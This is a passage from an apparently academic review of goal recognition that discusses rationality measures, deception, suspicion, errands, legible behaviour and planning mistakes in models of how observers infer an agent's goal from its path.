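The sigmoid assigns nearly all the probability to one goal, then switches to another. The ratio returns to favouring the first goal at x and continues to favour it, because that goal takes the most effort to reach from the start. The self-modulating formula changes its leading goal whenever the sigmoid does, but its probabilities are less extreme. By z, its highest and lowest probabilities are only 0.07 apart, compared with 0.59 for the sigmoid.

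Masters and Sardina also claim that if one path is strictly less rational than another, the probabilities of any two goals move closer together. They only sketch a proof, and their own figures contradict the claim. From x to y in the zigzag, the cost of reaching every goal rises, yet the gap between the first two goals grows from 0.04 to 0.33. The agent has wasted effort but has also moved towards the first goal. The claim can fail even when the waste is the same for every goal. On the example grid, the loop widens the gap between B and C from 0.12 to 0.23, because both gain probability from A and C gains more. However, if the extra waste is the same for every goal and one goal is more probable than the rest, that goal's probability does fall.

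Masters and Sardina leave open how an observer should regain confidence once an agent seems to be behaving rationally again. On the grid, the existing formula already restores some confidence. If the agent finishes the loop and then walks straight to A, the rationality measure stays at 0.6 because the four wasted steps still count, but the probability of A rises from 0.62 to 0.94 because the agent is moving away from B and C.

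### A test with human players

Le, Singh and Miller (2021) tested the self-modulating formula on people in *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*. They had 30 players steer a vehicle to a goal on maps of 10 by 10 or 13 by 13 squares, with three to six candidate goals. In the first round, the players simply went to their goal. In the second, they tried to mislead an observer who did not know the goal. In the third, they knew that the researchers were tracking their gaze, so they also tried to mislead with their eye movements. Each player completed ten maps per round.

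Le and colleagues compared the plain exponential with the self-modulating formula, using γ = 1. Neither formula uses gaze. The table gives the average probability each formula assigned to the true goal.

| Round | Plain exponential | Self-modulating, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest path | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Deceptive path | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Deceptive path and gaze | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The self-modulating formula did slightly worse in every round. The two formulas converged on the correct goal equally early because they always rank the goals in the same order. Le and colleagues explain that a lower β evens out the probabilities but doesn't help identify the real goal when someone is hiding it. In a second study, with 40 people playing the board game Ticket to Ride, the two formulas gave the same averages.

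These results are evidence against using the formula to find a deceiver's goal. They are weaker evidence about whether it achieves its main purpose, which is to avoid unwarranted confidence. Testing this would require checking how often the leading goal is correct when the formula gives it a probability of, say, 0.6. A value of γ above 1 would also have lowered confidence more sharply.

The formula also assumes that a wasteful path is weaker evidence for a goal, which is not always true. Elhadad and colleagues designed GRAIL on the premise that even noisy or biased behaviour has a distinctive pattern for each goal. Treger and Kaminka (2021), in *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, propose that people match what they see to plans they already know, then infer the goal from those plans. Their preliminary algorithm, which combines this idea with the assumption of rationality,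 fitted earlier experimental results better than existing algorithms. If they are right, someone who recognises a familiar but roundabout route could be sure of the goal even though the rationality measure is low.

### How to read a low score

The rationality measure depends on which goals the observer lists. The first section showed that adding "go to (3,2), then to A" makes Path 2 optimal for one candidate, which raises the measure from 0.6 to 1. A new candidate can raise the measure a lot even if the path is wasteful for that goal. Suppose the observer adds a goal at (60,0). Path 2 wastes four steps on the way there too, but the ratio is 60/64, so the measure rises to 0.94. An observer who lists distant goals will therefore tend to find agents more rational than one who lists only nearby goals.

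The measure also depends on the relative costs of moves. If moving north or south in column 3 costs 0.25 instead of 1, the loop in Path 2 costs 1 in total and the measure is 6/7, or 0.86. Multiplying every cost by the same factor does not change the measure, because both parts of the ratio scale equally. It does change the probabilities, because the cost differences scale while β stays fixed. If every move on the original grid costs 2, the self-modulating probability of A after Path 2 rises from 0.62 to 0.80, although the agent has taken the same steps.

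No score marks exactly where behaviour becomes irrational. An agent two squares from its only candidate goal that takes one step away and then returns scores 2/4, or 0.5. An agent that takes 100 steps on a journey that needs only 60 scores 60/100, or 0.6. Most people would probably find the second agent's behaviour stranger, even though it scores higher. To choose a threshold, an observer would need to know how agents usually score on journeys of similar length with a similar list of goals.

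An observer also can't tell from a low score why the agent wasted effort. A careless agent, a confused one and one that posted a letter at (3,2) could all take Path 2 and score 0.6. Deliberate deception can look the same. Masters and Sardina cite a study in which most people who drew paths intended to deceive drew very long ones that spiralled or zigzagged. A low score is a reason to look for an explanation, but finding one requires other evidence.

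### When people find a path suspicious

Human observers often respond to this uncertainty with suspicion. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, argue that suspicion requires both doubt about an agent's goal and the possibility that the goal is harmful. They therefore mark some candidate goals as risky.

They call behaviour undirected if the agent returns to a state it has already been in or stops moving. Loitering is undirected behaviour at a certain distance from a risky goal. That distance is the radius within which the goal is sure to be the most probable one:

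radius for g = the smallest value, over every other goal h, of (cost from g to h + cost from start to g − cost from start to h) / 2

For A on the grid, this gives (12 + 6 − 6)/2 = 6 when h is B and (10 + 6 − 8)/2 = 4 when h is C, so the radius is 4. During the loop in Path 2, the agent revisits squares and stays between 3 and 5 steps from A. The loop is a small detour if A is a shop, but it closely fits the definition of loitering if A is something the agent could sabotage, and the rationality measure is 0.6 in both cases.

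To find out what people consider suspicious, Masters and colleagues recruited 30 adults online and showed each of them 15 videos, which produced 430 valid responses. The videos covered three settings:

- In a warehouse, robots pushed boxes to storage areas or stole them by pushing them out through a doorway.
- In a hospital, robots went to charging points or to MRI scanners, which it was dangerous for them to touch.
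- In a delivery network, trucks and planes carried three types of chemical that could make an explosive if all three reached the same place.

The participants knew which outcomes were dangerous but not what each agent intended. They could press a "Suspicious" button, which then allowed them to press "Stop", or they could press "Safe" to end the video. Masters and colleagues recorded whether and when the participants pressed each button.

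Each participant saw five types of behaviour in every setting. Two were efficient paths, one to a safe goal and one to a dangerous goal. In the loitering videos, the agent went efficiently towards a dangerous goal, moved randomly near it for a while and then finished the task. In the obfuscation videos, a safe goal and a dangerous one seemed about equally likely for as long as possible. In the deception videos, the agent repeatedly appeared to be heading somewhere other than its goal.

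| Behaviour | Pressed "Suspicious" | Pressed "Stop" | Average steps before "Suspicious" | Average actions from "Suspicious" to "Stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, safe goal | 23% | 12.6% | 13.6 | 0.7 |
| Efficient, dangerous goal | 91.7% | 81% | 16.2 | 2.5 |
| Loitering | 87.4% | 81.6% | 22.3 | 8.2 |
| Obfuscation | 84.7% | 74.1% | 23.9 | 2.6 |
| Deception | 88.4% | 79.1% | 30.2 | 4.4 |

Participants reacted strongly to where the agent seemed to be going. They were most likely to flag the efficient path to a dangerous goal, so suspicion did not require wasted effort. Roundabout movement also mattered, but it delayed suspicion in the deception and obfuscation videos. Agents in those videos were on average 11 to 12 steps from the nearest danger when participants flagged them, compared with nearly 15 steps for loitering agents and for efficient agents going to a dangerous goal.

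Masters and colleagues conclude that people found loitering the most suspicious behaviour. Suspicion of loitering did last the longest. Participants waited an average of 8.2 actions between flagging a loitering agent and stopping it, or about 26% of the agent's whole plan, compared with 8 to 12% for the other behaviours that led to danger. But they flagged loitering slightly less often than the efficient path to danger. They may also have waited longer simply because a loitering agent stayed near the danger without acting, whereas the others went straight to it once they were close. The waiting times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.5 actions for loitering.

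Participants stopped loitering agents sooner in the delivery network than in the other two settings, possibly because too much was happening at once for them to follow. They were also more likely there to flag an agent that was efficiently pursuing a safe goal. A few of the printed p-values do not match their test statistics, so some of the finer statistical comparisons need caution. For example, the paper reports p = 0.687 for an F value of 7.67 with 4 and about 275 degrees of freedom, which should give a p-value well below 0.001.

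## Several goals, changing goals and goals missing from the list

The measures described so far compare an agent's path with the optimal route to a single goal that the agent keeps throughout. An agent that runs an errand, changes its mind or wants something the observer has not listed can therefore score badly on all of them even if it wastes no steps. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) relaxed the assumption of a single, fixed goal in two ways and tested which version best matches people's judgements.

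### Models of errands and changes of mind

Their 2007 paper and the longer one from 2009 compare three models between them, and the 2009 paper adds a simple rule of thumb:

- Fixed goal. The agent has one goal and pursues it to the end, so any detour must be noise.
- Subgoal. With some probability, the agent has to pass through one particular square on the way to its final goal. Every square is equally likely to be that one.
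- Changing goal. After each step, the agent may switch to another goal, and each of the others is equally likely.
- Motion cue. The observer looks only at the latest step and assumes that the agent is heading for whatever it has just moved towards.

All four models use the softmax with rationality parameter β. The subgoal model reduces to the fixed-goal model when the probability of a subgoal is zero, and the changing-goal model does so when the probability of a switch is zero. If the agent picks a new goal at random after every step, the changing-goal model reduces to the motion-cue model, because earlier steps carry no information about the current goal. The 2007 paper labels the subgoal model M2 and the changing-goal model M3, and the 2009 paper swaps the two labels.

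Each model explains Path 2 differently. Under the fixed-goal model, the agent took two stray steps north and then corrected them. Under the subgoal model, it went to (3,2) to reach a subgoal there. Under the changing-goal model, it set off for A, switched to C at (3,0) and switched back at (3,2). The motion cue does not mark any of the path as wasteful, because every step brings the agent nearer to at least one of the three goals. An observer who judges one step at a time will notice waste only when a step leads away from every goal.

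### Three maze experiments

Baker and colleagues tested all four in 2009. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move and, partway along its path, rated three marked goals.

In the second experiment, another 16 people watched 95 animations of a moving dot, which the instructions called an alien. They saw the dot's whole path first, and then a red cross marked an earlier point on it. Participants rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at that point.

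In the third experiment, 23 people predicted an alien's routes through mazes that each had one visible goal. They watched the alien walk to the goal up to four times, from different places. After each walk, they saw two possible routes from a new starting point, one direct and one through a possible subgoal, and rated which the alien was more likely to take. The conditions varied whether the earlier walks included a detour, whether there was a wall, and how far the possible subgoal was from the final goal.

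The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average ratings. Baker and colleagues used cross-validation, which tests a model on data not used to fit it, so that a flexible model gains nothing just from having more parameters.

| Model | Goal partway along | Goal at an earlier point | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
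| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Motion cue | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The changing-goal model predicted participants' ratings best in the first experiment, but only narrowly, because the models made similar predictions for most of the animations. Their predictions differed mainly in mazes with a gap in the wall. When the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, and then moved in a direction that suited goals A and B equally, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an agent going to B would have used the gap. The motion cue ignores the earlier route, so it gave the two goals about equal probability. If the dot then stepped towards B, participants switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability. Only the changing-goal model matched both responses well.

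The fixed-goal model can explain detours only as noise, so it needed a β of 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the changing-goal model and 2.5 for the subgoal model.

The changing-goal model's lead in the second experiment is larger but less convincing. The fixed-goal and subgoal models infer one final goal for the whole path, so they could not follow ratings that changed along it. But asking about an alien's goal at one moment suggests that the goal may have been different at another, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have inclined people towards changing goals. They also told participants that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, which may have made the aliens seem noisier. In an experiment of the same design in the 2007 paper, the subgoal model reached 0.78, so how far it trails seems to depend partly on details of the model.

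In the third experiment, the subgoal model fit participants' predictions much better than the other models did. After seeing the alien go out of its way through the same square, participants expected another detour, and they were more confident when they had seen more walks or longer detours. They did not infer a subgoal when a wall explained the bend in the earlier walks. The fixed-goal model failed because it always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal, so it predicted more such changes but not specifically a visit to the same square.

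Baker and colleagues suggest that people infer the type of goal, as well as the goal itself, from the paths they see. To check whether this would be reasonable, they calculated how probable each model made the full set of paths in each experiment. The changing-goal model made the paths most probable in the first two experiments, and the subgoal model did so in the third. These were also the models that best predicted people's ratings. However, the researchers designed the paths themselves, so the result doesn't show how often real agents pursue subgoals or change goals. The switching probabilities used in models also vary widely. The changing-goal model fitted the first experiment best with a probability of 0.25 per step, whereas Chandra and colleagues used 1 in 100,000 in their animation software so that their simulated audience would slowly discount old evidence.

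### When a detour is evidence of an errand

If Path 2 continues to A, it takes 10 steps. That is four more than the agent needs if its only goal is A, but optimal if its goal is to visit (3,2) and then A. To judge whether the detour was noise or an errand, the observer needs to know how common errands are and how many places an agent might visit.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 90% of agents going to A have no other business, and 10% run exactly one errand, which is equally likely to be at any of the 49 squares between (0,0) and (6,6). With β = 1, let each wasted step multiply the probability of the path by exp(−1), ignoring the normalising constants in the softmax. The two explanations then score:

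- Noise: 0.9 × exp(−4) = 0.0165
- An errand at (3,2): 0.1 × 1/49 = 0.0020

Noise scores about 8 times as high as an errand. Now suppose the agent climbs to (3,4) before coming back, which wastes eight steps on the way to A. The score for noise drops to 0.9 × exp(−8) = 0.0003, but an errand at (3,4) still scores 0.0020, about 7 times as high.

In this model, each wasted step makes noise a less plausible explanation, but the prior probability of an errand doesn't depend on its distance, so a large detour is evidence of an unknown purpose. Masters and Sardina's rationality measure is lower for the long loop than for the short one, even though the long loop more probably had a purpose. When the agent is back at (3,0), the highest ratio for any listed goal is 6/10, or 0.6, for the short loop (from A) and 8/18, or 0.44, for the long one (from C).

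The simplified calculation exaggerates the case for the errand when the loop is short. With the normalising constants included, noise wins by about 21 to 1 for four wasted steps, while the result for eight stays at 7 to 1. Changing the assumptions matters more:

| Assumptions | Four wasted steps | Eight wasted steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% run errands, 49 squares, β = 1 | Noise, 8 to 1 | Errand, 7 to 1 |
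| 1% run errands, 49 squares, β = 1 | Noise, 89 to 1 | Noise, 1.6 to 1 |
| 10% run errands, 5 squares, β = 1 | Errand, 1.2 to 1 | Errand, 66 to 1 |
| 10% run errands, 49 squares, β = 2 | Errand, 7 to 1 | Errand, about 20,000 to 1 |

In the third row, the observer knows that the grid has only five places worth visiting and that the agent turned round at one of them. In the last row, the observer considers the agent so competent that it would not make even a short loop without a reason.

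A change of mind also becomes more plausible as the loop grows. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of switching goals after each step, split equally between the other two goals. Switching from A to C and back contributes a factor of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Keeping A at those two moments and taking the stray steps contributes 0.9 × 0.9 × exp(−4) = 0.0148, so the odds favour noise by about 6 to 1. For the longer loop, the odds favour changes of mind by about 9 to 1. But a longer loop doesn't help the observer distinguish a change of mind from an errand, since neither explanation treats the extra steps as mistakes.

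Repetition strengthens the evidence for an errand. If the agent makes the four-step loop on two separate trips, noise would have to account for it twice, while a regular errand at (3,2) explains both. The odds then favour the errand by 7 to 1, as they did for a single eight-step loop. The changing-goal model would need two more switches at exactly the same squares. People's growing confidence in the third maze experiment fits this reasoning.

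### The danger of overfitting

Baker and colleagues point out that a long enough series of subgoals can fit any path as closely as one likes. They give the example of someone who usually walks home from work fairly directly, with a few small deviations. Perhaps the person wanted to stop at the market one day and the post office the next, but an observer who explained every random step this way would never find a mistake.

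Bayes' rule protects against this if each extra errand lowers the prior. In the first row of the table, an errand has to account for about six wasted steps before it becomes the better explanation. If second errands are as rare as first ones, two errands have to account for about twelve. Statisticians call this effect the Bayesian Occam's razor, and it also makes movement goals a last resort.

This protection fails if the observer invents the errand after seeing the path and ignores how many others were possible. An observer who notices the loop, adds "visit (3,2), then A" to the list and gives it the same prior as A will favour the errand by 55 to 1. The errand's prior has to account for all the errands that would have seemed equally reasonable if the agent had gone somewhere else.

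Better evidence comes from watching the agent in other circumstances. If the walker goes a few blocks out of the way at the same place and time each day, that suggests a purpose. The evidence is stronger if the walker sometimes starts from a doctor's office or an offsite meeting and still passes through the same place. The psychologist Fritz Heider called this pattern equifinality, meaning that an agent reaches the same result from different starting conditions.

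### Goals that nobody listed

The number of possibilities an observer must consider grows quickly with the number of errands allowed. With three final goals and at most one errand, at any of 49 squares, there are 150 possibilities. Allowing two errands in either order adds another 7,056. The subgoal model in the third maze experiment could check every square as a possible goal or subgoal only because the maze was small. In most real situations, the observer cannot list every goal in advance.

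Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, propose that people think of a few possible goals as they watch an agent and then test them. In their model, a bottom-up process generates candidate goals from statistics about which subgoals tend to occur together, and a top-down process uses inverse planning to work out how well each candidate explains the agent's actions. The model combines the two with sequential Monte Carlo, which represents a probability distribution by a limited set of weighted guesses and updates the weights as evidence arrives.

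They tested the model with a task called Block Words, in which participants guess the word that someone is spelling by stacking lettered blocks. Ramírez and Geffner's similar problem gave the observer 20 words to choose from, but here participants had to think of the words themselves. Someone who sees I, N and G together, for example, might think of words that end in "ing" and then consider whether the other moves fit each one.

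Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their model with bottom-up guessing alone and with exact Bayesian inference over hundreds of words. Their model predicted people's guesses better than either, including how much those guesses varied. It was about as accurate as exact inference and needed far less computation. It also reproduced garden-path effects, in which a misleading early cue leads people to guess the wrong goals.

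The same approach would work on the grid. When the agent turns north at (3,0), the observer could look for anything of interest in that direction, such as a letterbox at (3,2), and add it as a possible errand. But a plausible goal gets no weight if the observer doesn't think of it. If the observer misses the letterbox, the loop will look like a mistake, and their confidence in that conclusion will be based only on the explanations they considered.

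### When the movement itself is the goal

Sometimes the agent wanted to walk the loop for its own sake, so there is nothing at (3,2) to notice. Schachner and Carey's experiments show when people infer this kind of goal.

In their first experiment, all 26 people who saw the character sort coloured balls said he intended to sort them. Another 102 people saw him make the same movements in an empty space. Of these, 49% said he intended the movements themselves, and 32% thought he had an outside goal, such as reaching for something overhead. Others mentioned dancing, exercise, ritual or entertainment.

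Schachner and Carey then checked whether these answers affected what people expected next. Participants watched a second video in which the character either continued his left-right pattern or broke it. Among participants who had seen the empty space, 84% of responses from those who had named a movement goal favoured the continued pattern, compared with 58% from those who had named an outside goal, which is no better than chance.

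The second experiment, with 62 people, varied whether the movement looked intentional. None of 30 participants thought the movement was the character's goal when a machine carried him along the route in his sleep, compared with 14 of 30 when he moved along the same route by himself. To find out whether people describe movements only because they have no better answer, Schachner and Carey also asked what the character was keeping secret. Nobody named the movements, and most participants said they didn't know or that there was no secret.

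The third experiment is closest to Path 2. The character held a star and jumped towards a box with a star on it. For some of the 154 participants he stopped there, and for others he turned back or went back and forth several times. The table gives the share of participants who named each type of goal, and a few named both.

| Movement | Movement itself | Outside goal |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the box | 0% | 93% |
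| Towards, away | 33% | 40% |
| Towards, away, towards | 40% | 50% |
| Towards, away, towards, away | 43% | 53% |
| Towards, away, towards, away, towards | 33% | 47% |

A single reversal was enough to make movement goals common, and further reversals had no clear effect. Under the errand calculation, though, more waste should make an unknown purpose steadily more likely. Later reversals may have added little because the first had already shown that the character was not going straight to the box. After five sets of jumps, many people still named an outside goal. Some explained the retreat by fear or hesitation, and others thought the character was teasing the box.

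If the movement itself is the goal, a shorter path is not an improvement. For example, a dancer who leaves out a loop has not done the dance. Schachner and Carey suggest that children may sometimes copy apparently pointless actions exactly because they take the movement to be the goal. In one experiment they cite, infants watched someone make a toy mouse hop across a table. The infants copied the hopping more often when the mouse stopped at an empty spot than when it stopped in a toy house.

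It may be impossible to tell from a single path whether an agent moved deliberately or wandered aimlessly. There are 4^7 = 16,384 ways to take seven steps on the grid. If an agent with a movement goal is equally likely to want any of them, Path 2 has a probability of 1/16,384, the same as for an agent that picks each step at random. If the agent then went back to (0,0) and repeated the same seven steps, that would favour a movement goal, because an agent performing a set routine would repeat them every time, while a random walker would do so on average once in 16,384 attempts. Schachner and Carey likewise suggest that patterned movement may be evidence of intention, although their experiments show that a pattern alone does not make people infer a movement goal.

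### Detours meant for an audience

An agent may also take a longer route to show someone where it is going, which roboticists call legible behaviour. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) describe earlier work by Anca Dragan and colleagues, whose robot arms exaggerated their reach to avoid pointing at the wrong object. People preferred these longer movements to the shortest ones and worked with the robot more fluently.

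In one example, a robot searches a building for people while a commander outside follows its position on a map. The commander doesn't know which room the robot is heading for. The robot takes a harder route that crosses obstacles but keeps away from the other rooms, so the commander can rule those rooms out. It has to plan using the commander's map, which doesn't show the obstacles, because the commander will use that map to interpret its movements.

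To find legible plans, Persiani and Hellström use a standard planner to generate up to 200 different plans for the true goal. They calculate what an observer would infer after each step of a plan. Their simulated observer starts from the ratio of the optimal plan's cost to the cost of a plan that passes through the observations, which Vered and Kaminka also use. A plan scores well if the observer's average certainty about the true goal, taken over all the steps, is high. An optional length penalty discourages very long plans.

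They tested this on ten problems in each of nine planning domains. When the observer saw every action and there was no penalty for length, the trade-off between legibility and plan length varied widely. In a campus scenario, the most legible plans scored 32% higher than optimal plans and were 10% longer. In a grid domain, they scored only 3% higher and were 35% longer. In block stacking, they scored 2.4 times as high but were more than six times as long.

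Some of the longest plans contained loops, which Persiani and Hellström found could raise legibility without limit in certain domains. This is probably because the score averages over every step, so an agent can improve it by lingering where its goal is already clear. A person watching might well find this confusing. The tests included no human observers, so it is unknown whether people would find the plans easier to read.

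Path 2 would be a poor signal for any of the three listed goals. A detour can point to one goal if it is a less efficient way to reach the others, but the loop in Path 2 favours none of the three. The loop could still communicate something else, such as that the agent is in no hurry or wants to be noticed.

Chandra and colleagues tested signals on human viewers. Their software chooses movements that lead a simulated audience to the intended conclusion. In one set of animations, a robot could help, hinder or ignore a small, weak character. A robot that took its best action often appeared indifferent when it was meant to be helpful, because it had no need to do anything visible. Among 98 viewers, the software's animations of helping conveyed the right relationship 73% of the time on average, compared with 6% for animations based on efficient planning. The figures for hindering were 62% and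 29%. The two methods did not differ reliably in conveying indifference.

A second experiment used wasted effort to mislead people about how hard a task was. An animated hopper dragged a light box uphill while moving as if the box were heavy. When 35 viewers compared pairs of videos, they judged this box heavier than an equally light one 95.7% of the time. In 68.6% of comparisons with a box five times as heavy, they still judged the light box heavier.

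The hopper's struggle convinced the audience but wasn't needed to move the box. An observer who assumed that the hopper cared only about getting uphill would wrongly infer that the box was heavy and see no wasted effort. An observer who knew the box's weight but didn't know about the performance would wrongly conclude that the hopper was bad at pulling boxes. Comparing the hopper's behaviour with and without an audience could help, because an agent that struggles only for show has no reason to struggle when it thinks nobody is watching.

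## Planning mistakes and false beliefs

The hopper struggled on purpose, but agents also waste effort because they plan badly, give in to temptation or have false beliefs. The softmax model treats all three causes as noise. In this model, an agent knows exactly how much effort every route takes but occasionally fails to take the best step.

### Why random noise is a poor model of error

Noise is a poor explanation for long mistakes, as it is for long errands. With β = 1, an agent at (3,0) that wants A walks two squares north with probability 0.0057 and four squares north with probability 0.00002. An agent with a bad plan, however, makes one mistake and then carries it out over many steps. Suppose the agent forms a bad plan to walk north on one in 100 visits to (3,0), and that half of these plans are two steps long and half are four. Each length then has probability 0.005. This is about the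 same as the probability of two steps north under noise, but about 245 times the probability of four.

Noise also doesn't explain why a mistake would recur. Each time the softmax agent visits (3,0), it has about a 1 in 900 chance of making the exact loop in Path 2, however often it has made it before. Many human errors do recur. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who allows only for random slips can predict this person's behaviour well, but only by concluding that the person prefers to smoke.

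An agent may repeat a behaviour because of a planning error or because it has a regular errand, so repetition alone does not show which is the cause. These explanations differ more in what they predict when circumstances change.

| Explanation of Path 2 | Next trip to A | What would change the agent's route |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Probably straight | Nothing in particular, since loops appear at random |
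| Regular errand at (3,2) | Loop again | Moving whatever the agent visits there |
| Planning error | Loop again | Removing the feature that misleads the agent's planning |
| False belief in a wall | Straight, because the agent has now seen clear floor | A new reason to believe in the wall |

### An agent that plans a few steps at a time

To recognise a bad plan, an observer needs a model of how agents plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built one in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, four years before their work on goals that nobody listed. Their modelled agent never works out a whole route in advance. It repeats four steps:

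1. It draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it will examine before it stops thinking. The budget averages 38 states in the main experiments.
2. It searches for a route. For each state it could examine next, it adds the cost of getting there to an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. It usually examines the state with the lowest total, f, but it chooses with some randomness, in proportion to exp(−f / search noise).
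3. If the budget runs out before it reaches the goal, it settles for a partial plan that leads to the last state it examined.
4. It follows this plan until the plan ends or something unexpected happens, and then it plans again.

The agent's mistakes come largely from the estimate in the second step. In a maze with locked doors, for example, the estimate may be the distance to the goal, ignoring the doors. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead will then walk towards a door it cannot open.

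On the open example grid the estimate is exact, so it doesn't mislead the agent. For an agent at (3,0) that wants A, the square to the east has a total of 6 and the one to the north has 8. With the search noise of 0.1 used in most of the experiments, the agent is exp(−20), or about two billionths, as likely to examine the northern square as the eastern one. This model therefore almost never produces the loop in Path 2 on open floor. It produces detours where some feature of the layout makes a bad route look good, so an observer using the model has to look for such a feature before calling the loop a planning error.

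The inference method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), uses sequential Monte Carlo, as the later model does. Each particle is a weighted guess that combines a goal with a partial plan that an agent with that goal might be following. SIPS extends a particle's plan only when the plan runs out or no longer applies, which saves a lot of computation. When a few particles hold most of the weight, SIPS copies them and drops those with little weight.

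Dropping guesses is risky if the agent later does something surprising. SIPS can also propose a new goal close to the agent's current position, or go back to roughly where a particle's path diverged from the real one and plan again from there.

### The key and the gem

The main test is a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, in which an agent walks through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Each key opens one door and can't be used again. In one example, the agent picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem and unlocks the first door on the way to the blue gem. It needed to collect two more keys first. With its only key gone, it can no longer reach any gem.

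SIPS gives no clear goal when the agent picks up the key, stops rating the red gem as likely when the agent walks past its door, and finally identifies the blue gem as the goal. A softmax model still rates the red gem as most likely after the failure. A method based on cost differences, like Ramírez and Geffner's, does not rate the blue gem as most likely even when the agent turns towards it. After the agent uses up the key, this method gives all three gems the same probability, although it had already ruled out the red one.

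The cost-based method fails because it assumes that every goal can still be reached. When a mistake puts a goal out of reach, the method rules that goal out, even though the mistake is evidence that the agent wanted it. In another failed attempt at the blue gem, the agent could still reach the yellow gem, so the method gave yellow as the goal. Masters and Sardina's rationality measure would have a similar problem. It would be zero in the first case, and in the second it would be calculated for a gem the agent never wanted.

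Mistakes that the agent can undo can also lead to wrong inferences about its goal. In a third example, an agent heading for the blue gem passes a key it needs, opens one door and then walks back for the key. The softmax model still rates yellow as the most likely goal, because its noise assumption makes an agent fairly likely to undo its last few steps by chance. SIPS, like human observers, switches to blue when the agent turns back.

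In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal at intervals along ten paths, six of which were suboptimal or failed. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with the softmax model.

The next table compares accuracy and speed on four problems. Each cell gives how often the method ranked the true goal first halfway along the path, then the average computing time per step. The last column is for a softmax model that received the test paths in advance, which no real observer would have, so that it could concentrate its calculations on the states that mattered.

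| Problem | SIPS | Softmax model | Softmax model given the paths in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 56%, 2.6 s | 42%, 0.2 s | 44%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems (3 goals) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 60%, 7.0 s |
| Block Words (5 goals) | 84%, 4.2 s | 49%, 64 s | 80%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion Detection (20 goals) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

The ordinary softmax model did no better than guessing in the second and fourth problems, which have too many states for it to calculate all the values. In Taxi, which has only 125 states, it had overtaken SIPS by three-quarters of the way along the path, with 92% against 67%. The table is therefore clearer evidence of the difficulty of computing every value in advance than of the harm done by assuming noise, which the failed plans above show better.

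SIPS also had an advantage in this test because the suboptimal paths came from the same kind of short-sighted agent that it models. When five people supplied the paths, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73% in Block Words, measured three-quarters of the way along each path. Its accuracy in Block Words fell to 43% when the simulated agent used a much cruder estimate of distance than the one in SIPS's model. On optimal paths in Doors, Keys & Gems, the cost-based method was right every time, compared with 73 to 80% for SIPS, though that method could take up to 30 times as long.

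### Slips, bad plans and muddled goals

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two kinds of error to this planner. An action mistake is a slip, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. A goal mistake is an agent's temporary confusion about its goal, such as misspelling a word it wants to build. In the model, the agent occasionally swaps its goal for a similar one and may later correct the mistake.

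Their example of the difference between a slip and a bad plan is someone who leaves the house without keys. If the person turns back after one step, that step could be a slip, but if they turn back at the bus stop, they probably forgot to plan for the keys. This is the same contrast as the one between taking two and four steps north on the grid.

To find out whether people reason this way, Alanqary and colleagues showed them animations and asked at various points which goals were most likely. Some paths were optimal, and others contained a particular kind of mistake. The analysis included 18 people for the key puzzle and 27 for Block Words, which this time had five candidate words. The full model's correlation with average human judgements was the highest of the models tested in both tasks, at 0.87 in the key puzzle and 0.86 in Block Words.

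In one key-puzzle animation, the agent wasted a key on the first of two doors to the red gem. When it did, people concluded that it wanted the red gem, even though they could see that it would never get there. The softmax model's inference shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could reach without a key. In Block Words, when the agent had spelled "paer", people recognised a misspelled "pear". The softmax model rated "reap" as more likely, because turning "paer" into "reap" takes fewer moves than turning it into "pear".

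The softmax model could match people's judgements in the key puzzle only by assuming a very erratic agent, with a best-fitting β of 0.125. On the open example grid, an agent with that β would be 78% as likely to step directly away from its goal as directly towards it. Fitting a single noise level to planning mistakes therefore makes the agent's ordinary steps look nearly random too.

The full model was not best for every kind of mistake. Models with only action noise did slightly better on slips in the key puzzle. In Block Words, the softmax model also did well on planning mistakes, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two actions, and modelling plans helps an observer little when the bad plans are that short. The version of the model without slips did worst in Block Words, so even a realistic model of planning needs to allow for random error.

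Participants could infer the goal without noticing the agent's mistakes. After each of the last two animations, Alanqary and colleagues asked whether the agent had made a mistake. Nobody reported a mistake when there was none, but participants noticed 81% of the real mistakes in the key puzzle and 70% in Block Words. They correctly identified action mistakes only 20% of the time. A method that matches people's judgements about goals may therefore be poor at detecting whether a path was suboptimal, and high correlations like those above do not measure this ability.

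### Temptation and the long way round

An agent that knows the map and plans well can still make errors because its preferences change over time. Evans and colleagues model this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k controls how impatient the agent is. Such an agent may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, it changes its mind and takes the $100.

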